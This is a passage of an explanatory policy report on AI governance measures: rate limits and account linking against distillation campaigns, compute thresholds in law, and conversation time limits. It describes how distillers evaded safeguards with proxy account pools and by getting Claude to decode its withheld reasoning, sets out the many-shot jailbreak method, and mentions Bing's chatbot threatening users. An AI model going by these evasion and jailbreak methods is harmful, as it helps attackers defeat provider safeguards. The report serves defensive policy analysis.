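| Alibaba, each account on the peak day | 3 million ÷ 3,500 | 860 |
| One power user of Claude Code | 54,170 ÷ 120 days | 450 |
| Zhipu, each account in June | 770,609 ÷ (273 × 10 days) | 280 |
| Agent use on one software project | 19,323 ÷ 70 days | 280 |
| Each *TraceLab* developer | 357,161 ÷ (43 × 240 days) | 35 |
| Alibaba, each account from April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million ÷ (25,000 × 45 days) | 26 |
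| Xiaomi, each account in March and April | 400,000 ÷ (1,500 × 20 days) | 13 |
| Moonshot, each account | 300,000 ÷ (5,380 × 10 days) | 6 |

The units don't match perfectly, since an "exchange" in Anthropic's count may not be the same as a call or an agent turn. The Zhipu figure is calculated as if all the traffic went through the 273 accounts, and the account total in the Alibaba letter probably includes many that didn't last the full 45 days. Even so, accused companies are at both the top and the bottom of the table, with all the ordinary developers in between, so no daily limit separates the two groups.

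With a limit of 450 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 6,700 accounts on its peak day instead of 3,500. That would have been a real obstacle, but probably not a prohibitive one for a company that, according to the June letter, had gone through almost 25,000 accounts in six weeks. The same limit would have stopped the power user on any day busier than average.

A limit of 450 requests a day per account would not have hindered Moonshot, which could have sent all 300,000 requests through 67 accounts and had 80 times that many. To stop the average Moonshot account, the provider would have had to set the limit below six requests a day. That would also have interrupted ordinary coding sessions, since the median session in *TraceLab* takes about 16 calls. Reading the prompts wouldn't have been an easy alternative, because many of them were real work from Kimi customers.

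### Linking accounts, attributing networks and checking identity

If a provider counts Moonshot's 5,380 accounts as a single customer, it sees 30,000 requests a day, more than 60 times what the power user sent. But the provider first has to work out that the accounts belong together, which is difficult.

Linking software looks for things that unrelated customers rarely share. It might join two accounts that pay with the same card, then add a third that uses the same server as one of them, and apply the limit to the whole group. In February, for example, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and synchronized traffic on accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. To avoid such links, an attacker has to get a separate card and network address for each account and vary when each one is active, which costs money and slows the collection. Alibaba did some of this with its first pool of nearly 5,000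 accounts, which used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes.

Linking accounts may identify a reseller without showing which company is collecting the answers. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

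This is one reason Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious activity to a specific organisation before acting, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. In the February cases, it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's published product plans. An attacker whose accounts are banned one at a time only has to replace each one, but if the provider bans the whole network, the attacker loses everything it has spent on those accounts at once and needs a reserve to keep going. Alibaba had a reserve, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first.

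Attackers can react quickly in other ways. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An investigation that takes weeks may identify the attacker only after they have most of the data.

Identity checks raise the price of each account because the attacker needs a real person's documents or a convincing forgery. Suppose, for illustration, that a fake account costs $1 without a check and $30 with one. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would then cost about $161,000 instead of $5,380. Anthropic can demand verification when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts protects most customers' privacy, but it works only if Anthropic notices the signs first.

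Some sources of data require no new accounts. Stolen API keys can belong to companies that would pass any check. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not MiniMax's, apparently to collect users' prompts and the models' responses.

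In these cases, a provider can still make each transcript less useful. For instance, Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around a related protection by saving the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then getting Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

### What the accused companies and others dispute

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and pointed out that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. This is a reasonable reply to complaints about distillation itself, but it doesn't address the fake accounts.

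Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the forwarded requests and that DeepSeek didn't answer an inquiry sent outside office hours.

US officials had earlier claimed that Moonshot distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out in response that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, which would have left about two weeks to train a new frontier model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who objected to the lack of evidence and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian's point about Fable is a good one, but the campaigns in the September report mostly targeted the older Opus models.

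*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an interview in which Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic added SenseTime to the companies it accused.

Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped. In a joint advisory, three US security agencies call distillation the core of how the Chinese companies build their models (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design (AsiaOne). Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

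None of these objections addresses how the traffic was spread across accounts. According to CyberScoop, the US advisory also describes requests routed across different accounts and platforms. But the account counts used to calculate the averages come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

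## Setting a training compute threshold

A training compute threshold applies while a developer is still building a model, whereas rate limits and account checks only start to work once customers can use it. A developer whose training run exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties, usually to test the model and report to a regulator.

Regulators chose to count operations mainly because capability tends to rise with compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a language model and its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Lower loss usually comes with better results on practical tasks, though less regularly. Developers can also estimate the total compute before training starts, because a large run uses thousands of chips for months and has to be planned. Outsiders can then roughly check the figure from the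 number of chips and how long they ran, without seeing the model or its data.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of the idea, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that compute also tracks cost. They estimate that the chip time costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶, which few universities or small start-ups could afford. These estimates assume cheap rental and exclude staff and all the experiments before the final run.

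### Estimating the compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 24 trillion tokens, the result is 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

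The formula is crude but works well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. The gap would be larger for a model trained mostly on very long texts, because the formula leaves out some operations that increase with text length.

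Many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters. For example, a model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens has a training compute of about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all 600 billion would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

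The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, typically 20 to 60% for language models. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most developers use. At 40% utilisation, 4,000 H100s would finish the 24-trillion-token run in about 73 days.

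If a regulator knows the number of chips and the dates but not the utilisation, it can assume it was between 20% and 60% and estimate that the same run used between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The regulator could then catch a developer who declares a tenth of the true figure, but it couldn't settle a case close to the threshold.

Better information narrows the range. For 23 models with enough published detail to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). They also suggest asking cloud companies for usage records, protecting whistleblowers and looking more closely at any model that performs suspiciously well for its declared compute. Spreading training over many sites makes a large run harder to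 spot from the size of any one data centre, but doesn't change the total the developer must declare.

Regulators currently depend heavily on what developers tell them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three civil society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, raised this issue in an open letter in November. They want the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about compute use.

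### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework |
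| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and red-teaming results |

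A provider can contest the EU's presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A provider that knows its model will exceed the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training hasn't finished.

Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, take a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical talks with providers as its first choice, to be tried before it uses these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the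 AI Office's first requests for information*.

It is hard to say how many models the EU threshold covers. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, with an official figure above 10²⁵, and a few others that outsiders had estimated to be above it, such as GPT-4. Erben and colleagues' forecast for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months. The explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates of hundreds within a few years.

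*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. With 100 models above the threshold, each person would have almost three to evaluate, leaving little time to evaluate each one thoroughly. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher and keep the heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, so they should have far fewer developers to supervise.

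The Commission can raise the EU's threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, on the AI Act Service Desk, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

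The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a different use for thresholds, in an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require declaration, approval and oversight above 10²². It would also prohibit post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after the main run, above 10²³ operations.

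The 70-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion tokens triggers no presumption in the EU but would be six times over MIRI's prohibition threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10²² operations costs about $7,000, and eight H100s at 40% utilisation could complete it in about five weeks. A regulator with a threshold that low would have to watch a very large number of small projects. Heim and Koessler say that, other things being equal, stricter duties should come with higher thresholds. MIRI combines a ban with a low threshold because it wants to keep anyone from getting close to a dangerous capability, rather than to pick out models for testing. The low threshold also leaves some margin for improvements in algorithms.

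### Better algorithms

The same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that trend has held since December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations then would now take about 6 × 10²³, well below the Act's threshold.

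Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress, not a trick by one developer to get around the rule, and that regulators can adjust the threshold. But it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, because the leading companies put their efficiency gains into even larger runs. A threshold set at 10²⁵ in December 2023 and raised fourfold a year to keep up with the frontier would now be 6.4 × 10²⁶.

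So a regulator that wants to keep covering models of the same capability should have lowered its threshold 16-fold, while one that wants to keep covering the most advanced models should have raised it 64-fold, leaving the two thresholds about a thousand times apart. These numbers depend on trends that may have changed, but the regulator's aim affects the threshold far more than the details of the estimate do.

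Erben and colleagues would move the threshold with the frontier, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that society adapts to older capabilities, and that a lower threshold would cover more models than anyone has time to assess. The point about adaptation seems right for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because good instructions are no less dangerous when models from ten more companies can provide them.

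### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, the student model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, but most of that compute isn't counted in the student's total. An article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and writers from Google DeepMind gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, but distillation has since become normal practice among frontier AI developers. Meta, for instance, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one.

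Counting the compute used to run the teacher only partly solves this. Suppose a student takes 10²⁴ operations to train, and its teacher has 400 billion parameters and took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so running the teacher over a trillion tokens adds 2 × (400 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ operations. The student's total is then 1.8 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth of the EU threshold, although its teacher's training compute was four times the threshold.

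Adding the teacher's training compute would raise the total to over 4 × 10²⁵, but that seems too high. The teacher may have had dozens of students, and nobody knows how to divide that compute among them. If the teacher belongs to a competitor, as in the campaigns against Claude, the student's developer can't measure the compute that went into the answers.

Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, causes similar trouble. Epoch AI estimates that generating it with GPT-4o, a stronger model, used about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. Recital 111 of the AI Act says to count the generation of synthetic data, while the American order did not say to. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if other developers could reuse the data, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model wrote what. Their rule would be easier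 to apply, but it would give developers a reason to shift compute from training to generating data.

The Commission's power to classify models below 10²⁵ gives some protection against the resulting undercount. But someone must first identify those models, which the threshold was meant to do.

### What counts as training

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the compute used in pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text. They argued that scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute, or 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. Many companies also fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure the compute again if fine-tuning counted.

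The argument about size soon weakened. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. The training also has a large effect relative to the compute it uses. OpenAI's o1 is probably a version of GPT-4o with reasoning training that used less than 10% extra compute. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, though part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

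A simple total that includes post-training counts every operation equally, even though post-training can add more capability per operation than earlier training. A developer could use post-training to go from 9 × 10²⁴ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, stay under the threshold and have a far more capable model.

A 2025 study by Erben, Heim and others recommends counting almost every operation by default. An operation counts if it directly changes the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the current state of that model. The table shows how the rule applies to some disputed cases.

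| Where the operations go | Proposed treatment | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | A growing share of training |
| Practice games or answers a model generates to train itself | Count | AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, used about 540 times as many operations to generate a move as to learn from it |
| A frozen teacher model | Count running it but not training it | Most of the teacher's compute stays outside the total |
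| Abandoned experiments | Leave out | They can teach the developer a lot, but don't change the final model |
| Several existing models combined into a mixture of experts | Count only the largest | Ten models of 10²⁵ operations each would count as 10²⁵, not 10²⁶ |

Erben and colleagues admit that the last rule could help someone hide compute, but they know of no evidence that developers are doing this. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks for it. A developer near the threshold could therefore track 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, leave out another 2 × 10²⁴, and not know that the real total was above 10²⁵.

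A regulator also has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and as a derivative of the original otherwise. This limit spares small companies that adapt a large model from the rules for new models, but they can still change its behaviour a good deal with far less compute.

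### Longer thinking at the time of use

A model can often do better if it works on a question for longer. This takes more inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model), which the training total doesn't include. The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that extra inference compute could undermine training thresholds, for instance if it let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform as if it had been trained with 10²⁷.

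Ruiloba Portilla compared models' benchmark scores, training compute and the number of tokens they used to answer. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed roughly 111,000 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to compensate (1.4 orders of magnitude), although these token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

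The exchange also has a limit. In his data, scores stopped improving after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at every inference budget. He compares groups of top-scoring models that differ in more than compute, so better data or algorithms may explain some of the difference. Still, the results make a jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ look unlikely.

This is less reassuring when a single answer could do harm. A company with millions of users can't easily afford 14 times as much inference for every answer, but someone who needs only one dangerous answer easily could. A model below the threshold may therefore be more dangerous in a determined person's hands than in ordinary use. Regulators could address this by testing models with a large inference budget, but they would first have to select the model for testing.

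Ord also worries that developers will let a model think for a long time, train a new model on the results and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of such a loop, but the conditions for it are improving because the cost of running a broad set of benchmarks has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year.

### Chips designed to fit under a limit

Nvidia's response to American export controls is a well-documented case of gaming a hardware threshold. In October 2022, the US restricted sales to China of chips that both reached a limit on processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of the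 more powerful H100.

This was legal, and the new chips were still very useful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, the US dropped the data-speed limit and restricted both chips based on their processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but fast memory, making it well suited to running finished models.

The 2022 rule failed because Nvidia could reduce one of the two quantities without making the chip much less valuable. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is harder to game, since a developer who cuts it also loses capability. That is true of a tenfold cut, but a developer who went from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴ would lose little capability. Such a small cut wouldn't do much harm either, because the regulator would miss a model only slightly weaker than the ones it catches. The more serious risk is that developers will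 move work into categories the rule doesn't count, such as generating reusable synthetic data or training a teacher model. They could then stay under the threshold and give up almost nothing, much as Nvidia did.

### The dispute over a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published a widely cited criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises it for policymakers. She argues that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is a poor guide to risk. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without more compute, and the risk also depends on who uses the model and for what. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those for birth weight or for obstacles near airports, where the link between the measured quantity and the harm is direct and well understood.

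As evidence, Cohere lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, does better than Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But by the standard formula, Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, because its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. The example still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

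Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They would use a threshold only to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to determine which safety measures a developer needs. They would handle problems such as discrimination and copyright through rules that apply regardless of compute.

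Since 2024, reasoning training and distillation have strengthened Hooker's case that compute is a poor guide to capability, but they haven't led to a better first filter. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, and testing every model afterwards would be far too much work. A crude threshold is therefore still defensible if crossing it leads mainly to notification and tests, and if a developer can be exempted from further duties when the tests find little risk.

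The EU's rule meets this condition only in part, because developers whose models cross the threshold must reduce risks and secure the model as well as test it. Heim and Koessler think the code of practice under the Act can resolve this by making the required measures depend on evaluation results. A quick way to contest the presumption would also help, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio have asked for one.

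Companies will complain if a threshold subjects their models to unnecessary tests, but a dangerous model below the threshold may attract no attention until it causes harm. Most of the political pressure will therefore be to raise the threshold, whether or not it should be raised.

### Choices for a rule-maker

The threshold should depend on its purpose. Heim and Koessler distinguish between models beyond the current frontier, at the frontier and below it. A threshold beyond the frontier covers few models but gives early warning of new capabilities. One below the frontier provides a margin of safety but creates a lot of paperwork. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because they thought the lower threshold would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

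Specialised models may need their own threshold. The revoked American order set a lower one for biological models because they need roughly a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models use. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a lower threshold works. There is less evidence that compute predicts the abilities of biological tools, for which good data often matters more, and a low threshold could cover many laboratories.

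Any fixed threshold will go out of date. It could instead be tied to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then follow the frontier automatically, but a leading company could influence its competitors' duties by choosing what to disclose, and developers wouldn't know in advance which rules would apply to them. Scheduled reviews are more predictable. Erben and colleagues suggest two a year, with technical experts involved. Compute at the frontier doubles roughly every six months, so each review would have to set a threshold that still made sense after another doubling. California uses a slower process, in which a state agency recommends changes to the definitions every year and the legislature decides whether to make them.

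Adding a financial condition can protect small developers. California's $500 million revenue test includes a company's affiliates, so a large company can't avoid it by training models in a small subsidiary. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, and a well-funded start-up can afford a very large run before it has many customers. A test based on training costs is more closely tied to the training run, but falling prices let larger runs stay under it. SB 1047 would have required a covered model to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed 10²⁶ operations. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, the bill would not have covered a run just over that threshold.

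The number of users is another possible criterion. A study for the Commission proposes it as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The EU already applies a similar rule to online platforms, which have extra duties above 45 million monthly users. A user threshold could cover a small model that a large part of the population relies on, which a compute threshold would miss. However, users can be counted only after release, and a model with few users could still help some of them build weapons.

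Capability tests come closest to measuring danger directly, but they are slow and expensive, and developers can sometimes change a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing much else. It makes sense to reserve these tests for models already flagged by a cheaper measure, such as training compute. A regulator could also test any model below the compute threshold whose public benchmark results match those of models above it. This might identify distilled and heavily post-trained models that the threshold misses.

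## Setting time limits on conversations

Unlike a compute threshold, a time limit interrupts someone who is using the model. Companies and lawmakers justify the interruption by saying that a model's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and that people who talk to a chatbot for hours may be growing dependent on it. A limit that helps with the first problem can easily do nothing about the second.

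### Reminders, caps and restarts

"Time limit" can refer to any of three mechanisms. They act partly on the user and partly on the model's context. The context is the text the model rereads before each reply, and it normally includes the earlier conversation.

| Device | What happens | What the user can do next | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A message suggests a pause or mentions the time | Dismiss it and carry on | The user's awareness of the time |
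| Hard cap | The service stops replying after a set time or number of turns | Wait, often until the next day | How long the user spends in the app |
| Forced restart | The conversation ends and the service clears its context | Start a new conversation at once | What the model has to work with |

A forced restart does little about dependence, since a user who has been talking for six hours can start again. A hard cap can limit dependence, but the context keeps growing if the user can return to the same conversation every day. Under a two-hour daily cap, that conversation can reach 60 hours in a month.

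Restarts can also do harm. Suppose a user says at message 20 that they want to die, and at message 200 asks about the height of a local bridge. If the service restarted the conversation at message 150, the model would receive the question about the bridge without the earlier message. Clearing the context removes whatever was weakening the safeguards, but it also removes the evidence that this user needs more care.

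### When a session starts and ends

A timer needs a definition of a session. The operator has to decide how long a pause must last to end a session (the idle gap), whether shorter pauses count towards the total, and which devices and products share a timer.

In text chat the server only records when messages arrive. Twenty minutes of silence could be slow reading or dinner. One workable rule counts the time between messages, but only up to a maximum *c* for each gap:

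active time = sum of min(gap, *c*)

With *c* set at 5 minutes, messages at 19:00, 19:03, 19:05 and 19:25 count as 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 minutes of active time, although 25 minutes have passed.

The other choices can matter even more. Suppose a service must show a reminder after two hours. A user talks to a companion character on a phone from 19:00 to 20:10, stops for dinner, and resumes on a laptop from 20:35 to 21:20. At 22:30 the user opens a second companion app from the same company and stays until 23:00. The user sends messages steadily except during the breaks.

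| How the service counts | Clock at 21:20 | When the reminder appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each device separately | 45 min on the laptop | Never |
| One clock per account; 15 idle minutes end the session | 45 min | Never |
| One clock per account; 30 idle minutes end the session; pauses count | 140 min | 21:00 |
| One clock per account; 30 idle minutes end the session; pauses don't count | 115 min | Never |
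| Daily total across the company's apps; pauses don't count | 115 min | 22:35 |

All five are defensible readings of "two hours of use", but three of them never produce a reminder. A daily total suits a limit meant to address dependence, because users cannot easily reset it by taking a break or changing devices. If the concern is that safeguards weaken, the operator should count the turns or tokens in the conversation rather than time, even if the user spreads them over several weeks.

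A cap on the number of turns is a poor substitute for a time limit, because fifty turns may be ten minutes of quick role-play or a whole day's work on a report.

### Reminder rules in China and the United States

The full text of China's measures fairly clearly requires the two-hour reminder for all users, though lawyers disagree about who must get it. Article 18 covers dependence and time in separate sentences, according to the translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If a provider finds that a user tends towards excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them prominently that the content comes from an AI. The next sentence requires a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, and doesn't mention dependence.

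The drafting history supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) that put the two-hour rule in its own article, with no condition about dependence. The draft required the reminder to tell users to pause. In the final version, the reminder only has to ask users to mind the time, though the text makes clear that it repeats every two hours. Neither version requires the service to stop.

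The rule doesn't specify how long a pause must be to end "continuous" use, so a provider could choose almost any row of the table above. Technical standards may eventually set that length. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for standards to support the new regulations.

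The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude services without such interaction, such as work assistants, customer service and educational tools. For minors, the measures go further than a reminder by banning providers from offering them virtual partners or relatives and requiring a minor mode whose settings include time limits. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), which is small for a large app, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

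American states have mostly chosen longer intervals. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists these rules as of June:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None required | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |

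These reminders mainly tell users that they are talking to an AI. They address the worry that people forget this, which is different from the worry behind China's two-hour message. California's law, SB 243, addresses both, since its message to minors must also suggest a break. In most of these states, a teenager who spends two and a half hours with an AI companion every evening could go a year without seeing a periodic reminder.

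### Limits that companies set themselves

Microsoft set the best-known early limit in February 2023. Soon after it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, users published long conversations in which the chatbot declared its love for them or threatened them. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and on February 17 it limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic and the service cleared the context.

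Microsoft said that most people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the 5-turn limit made a search tool only slightly less useful. It still annoyed enough users that the company began raising it within days. The same limit would make today's chatbots and coding agents almost useless. Later limits have mostly been meant to reduce the time users spend in conversation.

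Character.AI imposed a hard limit of two hours a day on minors until it ended open-ended chat for them. OpenAI took a much lighter measure in August 2025, adding break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions.

Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes optional controls for Claude. Users choose how much daily use triggers a reminder, and can mark hours when they would rather be doing something else. The settings apply on the web and in the desktop and mobile apps, so changing devices doesn't avoid them, but users can always dismiss the message and continue. The controls suit someone who loses track of time and wants help, but people who don't think they have a problem are unlikely to turn them on.

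### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

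Each of a model's replies depends on everything in the context, and a long conversation can contain hundreds of messages that push the model in one direction. Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) showed that an attacker can produce this effect deliberately. It filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a real harmful question. Models complied more often as the number of examples increased. The examples can all fit in one message, so a cap on turns or minutes wouldn't stop this attack. It could only help with the gradual drift of an ordinary conversation.

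OpenAI's later remedy was to read more of the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes new training that teaches the model to connect a request with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. It also introduces safety summaries, which carry such signs from one conversation to another. They work roughly as follows:

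1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about something a user said that could matter in a rare, serious situation.
2. The service keeps the note for a limited time.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT takes the note into account and may refuse details, try to calm the situation or suggest help.

With such a note, the model in the earlier example could connect the bridge question to what the user said before the restart. A safety summary could therefore make forced restarts much less dangerous.

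OpenAI tested the changes on conversations built to resemble difficult high-risk cases and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
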